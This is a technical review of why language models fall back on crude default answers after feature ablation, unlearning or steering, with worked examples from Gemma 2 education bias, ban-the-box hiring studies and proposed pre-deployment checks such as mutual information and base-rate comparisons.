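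For each pair of names, Khemais searched 364 attention heads and MLPs for up to six that restored the right answer when patched at the same time. One attention head, in layer 25, was in all five sets. Khemais then zeroed each set and measured how much of the score difference between the two versions of the sentence remained.

| Names | Score difference restored by patching | Score difference left after ablation |
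|---|---|---|
| Sarah and Tom | 99.9% | 16.8% |
| Alice and Bob | 96.3% | 22.4% |
| Mary and John | 100% | 24.5% |
| Lucy and Sam | 67.3% | 39.6% |
| Anna and Mike | 100% | 76.1% |

Khemais describes the result as "genuinely mixed". In four of the five cases, ablation removed most of the difference. This shows that the model became less sensitive to who gave what to whom, but not that it fell back on one name. For example, the original scores for Mary and John were 8.20 and −6.37, a difference of 14.57. If a symmetric ablation left 24.5% of that, the new scores would be about 2.70 and −0.87, and the model would still name the right person in both versions. Zeroing six random components for comparison would help show how much of the change was general damage.

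Patching and ablation gave different results for Anna and Mike. Patching six components restored the whole difference, but zeroing the same six left about three quarters of it. Other components may have compensated for the loss. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that backup components can do this.

Three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP. The effect of removing the two together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7% to 33% of the separate effects' combined size. In all three sets, the head and the MLP were in different layers. Khemais's formula for the interaction covers only a head and an MLP in the same layer, so these results don't test it.

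### A simpler rule and a more common one

Always taking a symbol literally is simpler than checking a marker first, but it isn't necessarily more common. The collapsed networks' answers meet one condition for a fallback, because they depend less on the input now that the marker no longer affects them, though they still depend on the symbol shown and the three pairs. Nobody has shown that the answers moved towards a base rate, and network 5 makes that unlikely as a general explanation. The ablation didn't backfire either, since Khemais was trying to disrupt the rule.

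Frequency could still matter indirectly. If a network is trained on one format more often, it may answer that format by a wider margin, and the theorem then predicts that the more common rule will survive a symmetric ablation. An easy test would be to train one set of networks with nine literal questions for every inverted one, and another set with the proportions reversed. If frequency decides the outcome, a symmetric ablation should leave the literal rule in the first set and the inverted rule in the second.

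The base rate is known for a different set of small transformers, which Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained in *Marginals Before Conditionals*. Each string of characters had K equally common answers, and a separate selector determined which one was right. Early in training, the networks ignored the selector and gave each answer a probability of about 1/K. They stayed at this base rate for hundreds or thousands of training steps, then learned to use the selector fairly suddenly.

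A network at the base rate, which spreads its guesses evenly over the K possible answers, has a loss (a penalty for poor predictions) of ln K. This is 2.3 for ten answers and 3.0 for twenty. A network that uses the selector correctly has a loss close to zero, so returning to the base rate would raise its loss by about ln K. When Sahasrabudhe zeroed attention heads in the first layer, one at a time, the loss rose by 3.1–3.7 for ten answers and 3.3–3.7 for twenty. The networks did worse than if they had ignored the selector and guessed at the base rate.

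These heads also read the string, so removing one may have destroyed information about which answers were possible. Using zero as the replacement value may also have caused some of the damage. Mean ablation, which Sahasrabudhe leaves to future work, would be a fairer test of whether the network can return to the base rate it learned first.

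## Explanations compared across the cases

Removing part of a model could make its answers cruder through at least seven mechanisms. The model could lose evidence, enter an unfamiliar internal state, rely on word frequencies, keep only broad distinctions, lose an inhibitor, switch to backup components or suffer general damage. Several can happen at once, and most could make Gemma 2 answer "Bachelor" for every teacher. Other measurements should differ between the mechanisms, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each answer and the effect of removing random features.

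### Lost evidence

The simplest explanation is that the model weighs evidence against a base rate, and the ablation removes the evidence. Bayes' rule describes this weighing:

odds with the evidence = odds without it × strength of the evidence

The strength is how many times more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other.

Suppose Bachelor is three times as common as Master, so the prior odds of Master are 1 to 3. If the job's details are nine times as likely with Master as with Bachelor, the odds become 1/3 × 9 = 3, or 3 to 1. Without the details, the odds return to 1 to 3. The probability of Master falls from 75% to 25%, but a model that always writes its most probable answer switches from "Master" every time to "Bachelor" every time.

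The ablation can change the answer without removing all the evidence. If it weakens the evidence for Master from 9:1 to 2:1, the odds of Master fall to 2:3 and the answer changes. If a job's details favoured Master 100:1, changing the answer would take much more ablation. This explanation therefore predicts that as engineers remove more features, answers that only narrowly beat the default will change first, and answers that already match the default will stay the same.

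Setting a feature to zero can also act as evidence against a class, like a negative test result, rather than just removing evidence for it. Suppose the base-rate odds of Master are 1 to 3, and a feature is active for 90% of Master jobs and 10% of Bachelor jobs. When the feature is inactive, it favours Bachelor nine to one. If the rest of the network treats the zero as ordinary inactivity, the odds of Master become 1/3 × 1/9, or 1 to 27, and the model gives "Bachelor" a probability of 96%. If zeroing only removes the evidence, the model still writes "Bachelor", but it returns to the base rate and gives it a probability of 75%.

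Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure this. They take two matched prompts with opposite right answers and place any replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the component's activity on the two prompts, and Δ is its activity on the other prompt minus its activity on this one. A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value from the other prompt.

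If a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, the neutral value is 2.5. Replacing the activity with zero gives a dose of −1.7 on the true statement and +1.7 on the false one, which pushes both towards "false". Tiwari and colleagues saw this kind of one-way shift when they removed features that supported "true" from Gemma 2. Zeroing an SAE feature that is 4 on Master jobs and 0 on Bachelor jobs gives a dose of −1 on a Master job, because zero is its value on Bachelor jobs. If few jobs activate the feature, its average is also close to zero, so mean ablation wouldn't be neutral either.

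A model could also keep its evidence but stop using it. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models false statements such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them either to follow the statement or to ignore it. In Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, a single direction in one layer controlled whether the model followed the statement. The same direction worked in related models not trained on the task. An ablation that happened to shift this direction could make a model ignore its prompt, but the model would then answer "France", a specific fact it remembers rather than a common answer. The education prompts contain no statements that compete with the model's memory, so this direction is unlikely to explain prior collapse.

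### Hiring without criminal records

"Ban the box" laws take evidence away from employers in a similar way, by stopping them from asking about criminal records on job applications. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant's name suggested he was Black or White and whether he had a felony conviction.

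Employers who could see criminal records called back 13.4% of applicants without a conviction and 8.2% of those with one, according to *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Among employers who had to remove the question about criminal records, callbacks for White applicants rose from 11.5% to 14.8%, while callbacks for Black applicants fell from 10.7% to 10.4%. The relative gap grew from 7%, which was not statistically significant, to 43%. White applicants with records gained the most, and Black applicants without records did worse.

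Employers apparently used race to guess at the missing criminal record. A GED, the certificate for people who leave school without a diploma, predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but it made no difference to callbacks. Agan and Starr conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. A model that loses evidence would likewise fall back on the base rate it has learned, which may be far from the real one, so comparing its answers only with labour statistics could miss a fallback.

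Economists disagree about whether these laws also reduced employment. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that the laws cut employment by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen recorded the laws. After the corrections, the estimates barely changed in one national survey, but in another, much larger one, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

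Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found that the laws had no systematic effect on the employment of less educated men between 2004 and 2019. For young Black men, they estimated that the laws lowered employment by three to four points up to 2014 and raised it by two points afterwards. The earlier drop came mainly from an implausibly large estimate for laws that covered only state government jobs. They suspect that the laws did little because governments rarely enforce them and many employers already hire people with records.

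None of these later studies repeats the callback experiment. They cast more doubt on the harm to employment than on the finding that employers used race as a substitute for a missing record.

### Unfamiliar internal states

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant answer as its inputs become less like its training data. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on unfamiliar material such as rotated digits and sketches of objects. The constant was usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the base rate of each label, meaning its share of the training data.

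A layer multiplies its input x by weights W and adds constants b, giving Wx + b. Unfamiliar inputs fit the weights poorly, so Wx shrinks from layer to layer and the constants make up more of the result. Kang and colleagues calculated the prediction a network would make from the constants alone, with the activity in a late layer set to zero, and found it was close to the best guess that ignores the input.

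The degree example also applies here if we convert the odds to scores by taking logarithms. The constants favour Bachelor by ln 3 = 1.1 and the job's details favour Master by ln 9 = 2.2, so Bachelor wins once the contribution from the details shrinks by more than half. The result is the same as if evidence had been lost, but the cause is how unusual the network's activity has become, whichever features the engineers removed. Removing enough unrelated features should therefore have the same effect.

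Ablation can probably create unfamiliar states, especially when it removes thousands of features at once. But Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs, not altered networks, and they found exceptions. One was adversarial inputs, which are changed slightly to fool the network. Attribution ablation may be more like these than like a rotated digit, because it also targets whatever affects the answer most.

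There are other reasons for doubt with language models. The best constant guess for a model that predicts the next word is the overall frequency of words, so a model that fell back on it completely would produce "the", not "Bachelor". But after ablation, Gemma 2 still wrote valid education labels about 96% of the time. Its layers also have no b terms, so the constants would have to come from something else, such as the wording that all the prompts share. When Sahasrabudhe zeroed attention heads in small transformers that had learned to use a selector, the transformers did worse than networks that guessed at the base rate.

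A partial drift remains possible. It would make the model less confident as well as more uniform, whereas zeros that act as evidence for "Bachelor" would make it more confident. The published education results include only the most probable answer, so they can't show which happened.

### Word frequencies in the output

A model may have all the evidence it needs and still give a more common answer instead of the right one. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 simple puzzles with one right answer. One puzzle was to decode a word by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model worked out every letter of "infidel" correctly, then wrote "infield". Another was to count identical letters. The model did well when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten,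 but for most other numbers it was never right.

To find where this preference came from, Zhang and colleagues had the model guess the decoded word before giving it the coded one. They then compared the resulting ranking of words with what each layer favoured during the real task. The ranking correlated closely with what some layers favoured, but not with what the others did.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned individual layers on puzzles whose answers never appeared in the test. Accuracy rose sharply, and the remaining errors no longer followed word frequency. The same training helped much less on multiplication, where every answer is a rare number. On the puzzles, the model had apparently been working out the right answers already, but its bias toward common words overrode them. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt also helped considerably on some puzzles.

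If such a preference is always present, a model would fall back on it when an ablation weakens the evidence. Stolfo and colleagues had found a direction that pushes a model towards the overall frequencies of words, but when Zhang and colleagues ablated it, Llama 3 did not improve significantly on the puzzles. Intervening on the direction that Minder and colleagues had found didn't help much either. These puzzles show a strong pull towards common answers, but nobody has yet eliminated it by ablating a single direction.

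Plain word frequency is a poor explanation for prior collapse. The model chooses a label by generating its first token, and "High" (for "High school") and "Master" are both more common English words than "Bachelor". "Bachelor" could still be the most common label in lists of jobs and degrees, but Shan and Mueller didn't check this. Renaming "Bachelor" to "Undergraduate" would help show whether the default depends on the label's wording or its meaning. If the default moved to a different education level, it would depend on the wording.

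### Broad distinctions that survive

Networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli proved this for a simplified type of multilayer network, which learns to separate plants from animals before it separates one kind of animal from another. Broad distinctions come first because they account for more of the variation in the data. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues reported that more realistic networks similarly learn simple statistics, such as averages and word frequencies, before more complex patterns.

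A fallback could then reverse the order of training, with the model losing the fine distinctions it learned later and keeping the broad ones it learned early. That would explain why Gemma 2 might keep a default for professional jobs after losing the differences between them. This also assumes that the network stores broad distinctions more widely than fine ones, so that they survive an ablation, which learning them early doesn't guarantee.

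A network doesn't always learn a base rate first, either. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on a name task over the course of training. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The right answer is Mary. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model followed a specific wrong rule, which was to copy the repeated name. Its accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7%, even as it improved at predicting ordinary text. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other training runs.

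Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the fully trained model's activity at the second "John" with random numbers. Its preference for the right name, measured as a difference in scores, fell from 3.79 to −0.34, leaving it close to indifferent between the two names. The undisturbed model had scored as low as −0.75 early in training, so the disruption did not fully return it to its early habit. This result is more consistent with the model losing evidence than with its training being reversed.

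Some unlearning results suggest that a model can keep broad knowledge after losing details. Llama 2, for example, still linked Harry Potter with fantasy after losing the names of his friends. If the same happened in Gemma 2, only the professional jobs should have converged on "Bachelor". The altered model gave a counselor a high school education, which doesn't seem to fit that explanation.

### A missing inhibitor

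If the ablation removes an inhibitor, the tendency it suppressed should grow stronger, but the model's answers should still depend on the input. Strengthening the inhibitor should weaken that tendency.

In the name task, Pythia develops an attention head during training that lowers the score of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's weights into the early model, which produced 35–68% of the improvement that training eventually brought, depending on the model's size. Removing the head from a mature model should favour whichever name the prompt repeats. That would be John in one sentence and Mary in another, so the model would not be falling back on a base rate.

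Inhibitors also explain some of the results on refusal, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's guesses about unfamiliar people. They may explain why aligned Llama 3 showed weaker stereotypes about names than about "black" and "white".

In a second version of Shan and Mueller's test, Gemma 2 had to write the label before the job or name, and every race ablation increased racial bias. Messy formatting can't be the reason, because the output became easier to predict, with perplexity about 25% lower in the race tasks. The ablations probably removed useful information about race as well, since they substantially reduced accuracy at matching names to races, which removing an inhibitor of stereotypes shouldn't do.

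In prior collapse, the inhibitor would have to stop the model from answering "Bachelor" too often. Nobody has tested this by turning the education features up. Doing so should make "Bachelor" rarer for most jobs if the features are inhibitors, or exaggerate the differences between jobs if they carry evidence about each job.

### Backups and counterweights

Ablation sometimes changes a model's answers much less than expected. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed an attention layer, later layers changed their output and partly compensated for the missing layer. They called this the Hydra effect.

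GPT-2 small's handling of the sentence about Mary and John is the best-known case. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name, but removing all three lowers the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to eight backup heads that take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They find such backups by measuring how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone. In eight other models, this method was better than random selection at completing partial lists of important components.

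Ahmad and colleagues argue that many supposed backups are counterweights, which are active all the time rather than dormant until something breaks. A counterweight offsets part of a component's effect and stops when the component is removed. Suppose a component adds 4 to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts a quarter of that, leaving 3. An engineer who removes the component expects the score to fall by 4, to −1. It falls only to 0, because the counterweight has nothing left to offset, and the engineer might attribute the one-point difference to a backup.

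Removing a component gradually can distinguish the two. A dormant backup should do little at first and then switch on, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change in a straight line with the dose:

contribution = own effect + γλ

The coupling γ is negative for a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, including the version of Gemma 2 that showed prior collapse. Of 81 neurons and other directions that could respond, 68 followed the line, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. In GPT-2, they could test ten heads. Seven followed the line, all of them counterweights.

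This differs from the conclusion Rushing and Nanda reached in 2024, that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Gong and colleagues' results don't settle whether the suspected backups are backups or counterweights. After removing the main heads, they held the suspected backups at their normal output, and performance dropped sharply. The same drop would occur if these heads were counterweights, since a counterweight held at its normal output would keep subtracting 1 in the example above.

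In some cases, there may also be no repair to explain. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the difference between patching and ablation can look like repair even when no part of the network responds to the ablation, as long as several components do the same job.

All of these mechanisms predict smaller changes, so they explain failed ablations better than ablations that produced cruder answers. D'Souza's removal of single neurons in GPT-2, which had tiny effects, is an example of a failed ablation. A backup could cause a fallback only if it carried less detailed information than the component it replaced. Gemma 2 may have had such backups, because Shan and Mueller removed features only from every other layer.

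### General damage

A damaged model should also get worse at unrelated tasks, produce more invalid answers and give scattered replies. Removing the same number of random features should do similar harm. Many of the unlearned models, which wrote gibberish in reply to harmless questions, fit this description. Qwen 2.5 under strong steering also fits, since its general knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing.

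For prior collapse, the evidence of damage is mixed. The higher perplexity and the harm from removing race or gender features both suggest damage. But Shan and Mueller also counted the jobs for which the number of usable answers changed by more than a quarter, and by that measure attribution ablation, which caused the collapse, was one of the least disruptive ablations. Averaged over all the tasks, it caused such a change in only 2.0–2.4% of jobs, compared with 16.1% for correlation ablation, which reduced the education bias.

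Damage also does not easily explain why the answers converged on a sensible label. The explanation becomes hard to disprove if it adds that damage pushed the model into an unfamiliar state and Kang's drift then produced the label. Running the missing random control would be a better test.

### The cases compared

The table applies the three-part fallback test to the main cases. The last column gives the explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions, or "undecided" where the published data fit more than one. Some cases need none of the seven explanations, because the model used another cue or learned its new answers in training.

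| Case | Answers depend less on the input | They move towards a measured base rate | Targeted behaviour gets worse | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education features in Gemma 2 | Probably | Not shown | Yes | Undecided: lost evidence or general damage |
| Race in aligned Llama 3 | Not shown | Not measured | Yes, for implicit bias | Undecided: connotations of colour words or an inhibitor |
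| Gender cues removed with SHIFT | No | No | No | Switch to the intended cue |
| Misleading backgrounds in UrbanCars | No | No | No, but another shortcut causes more errors | Switch to another cue |
| Bird classifier trained on bad edits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost evidence |
| Llama 2 without Harry Potter | Yes | Partly | No | Deliberate training on generic answers |
| Option E after NPO unlearning | Yes | No | No | Undecided: general damage or avoidance of the other options |
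| Religion questions in steered Qwen 2.5 | Yes | No | Yes, among the questions it answered | General damage and more abstention |
| Invented facts about unknown people | Not measured | Not measured | No | Missing inhibitor |
| Cultural answers behind refusals in Llama 3.1 | No | No | No | Missing inhibitor |
| Lookup networks that lose a rule | Yes | No | No | Lost evidence, sometimes with an unequal push towards one rule |
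| Selector networks with heads set to zero | Probably | No, they do worse | No | Undecided: general damage or misleading zeros |
| GPT-2 without its main name heads | Only slightly | No | No | Undecided: backups or counterweights |
| Employers after "ban the box" | Yes | Not measured | Yes, for the racial gap in callbacks | Lost evidence, replaced by an exaggerated base rate |

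## Detecting the fallback before deployment

Most of the undecided cases lack the same few measurements, all of which engineers could make before releasing an altered model. The table lists them in order. Researchers have tried most of them separately, but none of the studies of debiasing, unlearning, steering or refusal combined them all.

| Step | Result that would suggest a fallback | What researchers have tested |
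|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the base rate | Different methods agree on one default | Several methods, on unaltered models |
| 2. Compare full answer distributions before and after the change | Answers move towards that default | Comparisons of totals and a few single jobs |
| 3. Measure how much the answers depend on the input | Dependence falls | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
| 4. Vary the strength of the intervention | Answers that narrowly beat the default change first | Sweeps are common, but nobody has tested this prediction |
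| 5. Repeat with random features and with mean ablation | Only the chosen features cause the shift, and it survives mean ablation | Yes, on other tasks |
| 6. Remove the "unknown" option | Forced answers become more uniform than the original model's | Only on models with no ablated features |
| 7. Test categories that nobody targeted | The shift may appear there too | Yes |

The base rate comes first so that it stays independent of the altered model's answers.

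### Measuring the default

Zhao and colleagues average a model's answers over three inputs without content: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. In a question about where somebody was born, "N/A" replaces the person's name. In the education task, it would replace one job in a list of eight. Engineers should try "N/A" in many lists, because the other seven jobs can affect the label.

The random-word method in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* doesn't work for the education task because each text is a job name, so a random word is just another job. The model's average answer over all 41 jobs would serve the same purpose.

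Engineers can then divide each answer's probability by its default probability. *RBCorr* (2026) points out that Zhao and colleagues' correction for biased answers amounts to this division. Suppose a model gives Bachelor 60% and Master 40% for some job, but 75% and 25% when the job is replaced with "N/A". The ratios are 0.8 and 1.6, so the job raises the probability of Master even though the model still answers "Bachelor". If the model had fallen back completely on its defaults, every ratio would be 1.

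This calculation needs the probabilities of all the answers, because the most probable answer can stay the same while its probability falls from 95% to 55%.

### Dependence on the input

Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the answer:

mutual information = H(all answers pooled) − average H(answers to one input)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p × log₂ p, which is 0 bits when the answer is always the same and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is zero if the model's answer probabilities are the same for every input, whether it always gives one answer or varies among several.

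Shan and Mueller's figures for teachers, counselors and developers are enough for a worked example. Each job has eight answers, except that counselors have seven after the ablation. The calculation weights the three jobs equally and assumes that every developer answer other than Master was originally Bachelor.

| | Teacher | Counselor | Developer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor before | 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
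| Master before | 25% | 75% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Entropy before (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.544 | 0.954 |
| Bachelor after | 100% | 85.7% | 100% | 95.2% |
| High school after | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Entropy after (bits) | 0 | 0.592 | 0 | 0.276 |

Before the ablation, the average entropy of the three jobs is (0.811 + 0.811 + 0.544)/3 = 0.722, so the mutual information is 0.954 − 0.722 = 0.232 bits. After the ablation, it is 0.276 − 0.592/3 = 0.079 bits, so dependence on the job fell by about two thirds. (The rounded percentages in the paper give 0.236 and 0.077 bits.)

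The remaining 0.079 bits are probably noise. They come from a single "High school" answer, and the result would be 0.07 or 0.08 bits whichever job that answer belonged to. The figure before the ablation is also unreliable. Randomly assigning the same 24 answers to the three jobs would give an average mutual information of 0.07 bits, and at least 0.23 bits about 6% of the time. Three jobs are too few to establish that the model lost much, and Shan and Mueller picked these three as illustrations. The same calculation on all 41 jobs would be far more convincing.

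Entropy alone can miss this kind of failure. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes "template collapse" in models trained by reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning still varied from one attempt to the next, so its entropy stayed high, but it no longer depended on the problem. An estimate of the mutual information between the problem and the reasoning had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

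The method also works on free text, where no two answers are identical. It calculates the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning after each prompt in a batch, then checks whether the reasoning's own prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that didn't depend on its prompt would match correctly 1 time in 64. Engineers could try this on answers that an unlearned model makes up, but they would have to leave out words repeated from the question, because a repeated name would make even a generic answer easy to match.

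### Movement towards the base rate

Mutual information shows that answers depend less on the input, but not where they have moved. One way to estimate that is to treat the altered model as a blend:

after = (1 − α) × before + α × base rate

If a job had 75% Master before, the base rate is 25% and the altered model gives 35%, the answer has moved 40 of the 50 points, so α is 0.8. With many jobs and answers, the best-fitting weight is

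α = Σ (after − before)(base − before) / Σ (base − before)²

For the three jobs, the result depends on the choice of base rate. If the base rate is "always Bachelor", α is 0.92 and the blend accounts for 97% of the change, measured in squared differences. But "always Bachelor" comes from the model's own answers after the ablation. The only independently measured base rate in the published figures is the model's average over all 41 jobs before the ablation, when Associate was the most common answer. With that base rate, α is 0.27 and the blend accounts for 11% of the change. The answers for teachers and developers moved away from that average.

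Wang and colleagues prove that blending in a fixed distribution with weight α leaves at most 1 − α of the original mutual information, which allows a rough check. In the education example, about 34% remained, so α could be at most 0.66 if the blend were exact, but the best fit is 0.92. The stray "High school" answer causes this conflict. Without it, the mutual information would be zero and α would be 1.

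Nobody seems to have tried using the blend this way on an ablated model. This use also assumes that every input moves by the same proportion. An ablation probably moves inputs with weak evidence further, so engineers should also estimate α for each job.

### Varying the strength and removing random features

Engineers can reduce the chosen features by a quarter, a half and so on instead of switching them off, or remove them in growing numbers. Shan and Mueller removed 100 per layer. In most layers, a few dozen features held most of the attribution, and going from 100 to 200 would have added only 5–10%. Any collapse may therefore have begun well before the hundredth feature, and removing smaller sets would show when.

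In a small experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing the top 5, 10, 25 and 50 SAE features for copying repeated text lowered copying accuracy by 2.6, 4.7, 8.9 and 10.1 percentage points. Removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one point.

The curve can also help separate lost evidence from general damage, because general damage should produce invalid answers at about the same strength at which the shift appears.

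Beating random features isn't enough to show that an intervention is selective. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for SAE features that detect bad grammar. They removed the features that were most active on ungrammatical sentences and required three results:

1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, by more than after removing random features.
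2. The probability of grammatical sentences barely changes.
3. Ungrammatical sentences gain more than grammatical ones.

They tested 13 kinds of grammatical error in six models. Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 kinds clearly met the first requirement. Only one kind, in GPT-2, clearly met all three. For subject–verb agreement errors in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while removing random features lowered it by 0.021. But removing the 15 features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229, so the increase for ungrammatical sentences doesn't show that the search found a grammar detector.

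The equivalent check for education would look at jobs whose labels were already reasonable. If removing the features changes those labels as much as the biased ones, the features aren't specific to bias.

The random features also have to be active, since setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Hardy and Padó drew their random sets only from features whose average activity differed between the two kinds of sentence, which excludes features that never activated. Matching the random features to the chosen ones by average activity would be a stricter control.

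### When zero and mean ablation disagree

The Gemma 2 experiment also ablated attention heads in two ways, by setting a head's output to zero and by replacing it with its average. Zeroing one head cut the activity of an SAE feature that responded to the second appearance of a repeated word by 57%, which suggested that the head drove the feature. But replacing that head's output with its average raised the feature's activity by 7%. For a different head and feature, both methods cut activity by about 30%.

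Zeroing the head's output and replacing it with its average measure different things. Suppose the feature's activity is 10, and the head supplies 6 of that on every prompt. Zeroing the head cuts the activity to 4, but replacing its output with the average leaves the activity at 10. The head helps keep the feature active but carries no information about the current prompt. Some of the drop from zeroing may also be due to spoofing, Li and Janson's term for the false information that a zero can supply.

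Mean ablation can mislead too. In this experiment, the average came from prompts that all contained a repetition. If the head sent the same "this word is a repeat" signal on every prompt, the average would preserve that signal, and the head would look unimportant. Averaging over prompts with and without repetition would be a fairer test.

For the education task, the average should likewise cover all 41 jobs, because a feature's average for teachers would still carry the information that the job is teaching. If the answers still converge on Bachelor when every feature is set to its average over all the jobs, the collapse wasn't caused by setting features to zero. If they don't converge, the collapse may have depended on the choice of zero. The experiment used one layer of one model, so it can't show how often the two methods disagree, but running both takes little compute.

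### Forced answers and untargeted categories

When a test offers "unknown" as an answer, engineers should run it with and without that option on both the original and the altered model. Steering made Qwen 2.5 abstain more, which hid a rise in bias among its remaining answers. If the two models make the same choices when they can't abstain, the intervention mainly changed how often the model abstains. If the altered model's choices are more uniform, the intervention changed more than that. Shuffling the order of the options helps rule out a model that always picks the same letter.

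The education ablation shows why it is useful to test several categories. Removing the attribution features for education lowered the gender score from 0.686 to 0.619 and the race score from 0.910 to 0.821, both improvements of about 10%. The same ablation caused prior collapse, but a team that tested only race and gender would have approved it.

### Five error metrics

Shan and Mueller calculated five measures of unintended harm. The table compares the published results for attribution ablation, which caused the collapse, with those for correlation ablation, which improved the education score.

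| Metric | What it measures | Attribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Average change in each answer's share | 0.091–0.092 | 0.100 |
| Worst drop | Largest harm to any one group or job | 4.6–4.7 | Not reported |
| Majority amplification | Largest change in any group's overall share | Not reported | Not reported |
| Count instability | Jobs whose number of usable answers changed by over 25% | 2.0–2.4% | 16.1% |
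| Saturation | Shares of exactly 0% or 100% | 27.4% in one case | 56.5% |

Engineers relying on count instability and saturation could have ruled out the wrong method. Count instability can't detect a collapse, because a model that answers "Bachelor" every time still gives a usable answer every time. It is still worth keeping as a check for damage.

Saturation should detect a collapse, and it does for individual jobs. For teachers, three of the five possible labels originally had a share of exactly 0%. All five were at 0% or 100% after attribution ablation, but only two were after correlation ablation. The averages don't show this because they combine all the tasks, including gender tasks with only two labels, where any job that always gets the same label is fully saturated. The comparison in the table is also uneven because Shan and Mueller give no average for attribution ablation and the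 27.4% comes from features chosen for race.

The worst drop indicated a problem, and Shan and Mueller concluded from it that education was the riskiest category to alter. But the drop may reflect a single job, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is.

Majority amplification would probably have been the most useful measure. "Bachelor" made up 31.1% of the answers before the ablation, so its share would rise by 68.9 points if the model gave that answer every time. A small rise would show that the three published jobs were unusual. Engineers would still need to measure mutual information as well.

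### Searching for side effects automatically

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular problem. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, instead has language models look for differences:

1. The original and altered models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ.
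3. A cheaper model reads this description and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models better than chance.

The test is set so that, on average, no more than about 5% of accepted descriptions should be false discoveries. An accepted description helps tell the models apart, but individual statements in it can still be wrong.

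To check the method, Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. The method identified the trait in every run from prompts on other subjects, and the trait showed up in 65% of those subjects on average. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it. An automated judge decided whether a description matched the trait. It agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, and the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

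They then tested three real interventions: training a model on another model's reasoning, editing ten facts, and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter unlearning. None of these was steering or feature ablation. One of the fact edits changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model then tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics and to describe entertainers as political figures.

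For the unlearned model, the method accepted none of 135 descriptions based on personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 based on unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The model left more blanks, got more people's roles wrong and gave vaguer answers. These differences were slight. Given one answer from each model, the judge would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The number of descriptions accepted also depended on the judge. In a comparison across all three sets of prompts, the method accepted 10 descriptions of the unlearned model with Alibaba's Qwen3 as judge, one with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

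This method could easily miss a fallback because the judge sees one answer at a time. If each answer covered a single job, "Bachelor" for a teacher would look normal from either model. Three quarters of the original answers for teachers were also "Bachelor", so even a perfect judge could rank the teacher answers correctly only 62.5% of the time, counting ties as half. That is below the roughly 63.8% that the strictest version of the test requires with 200 judgments per description. Showing the judge a batch of answers to different questions would make uniformity much easier to see.

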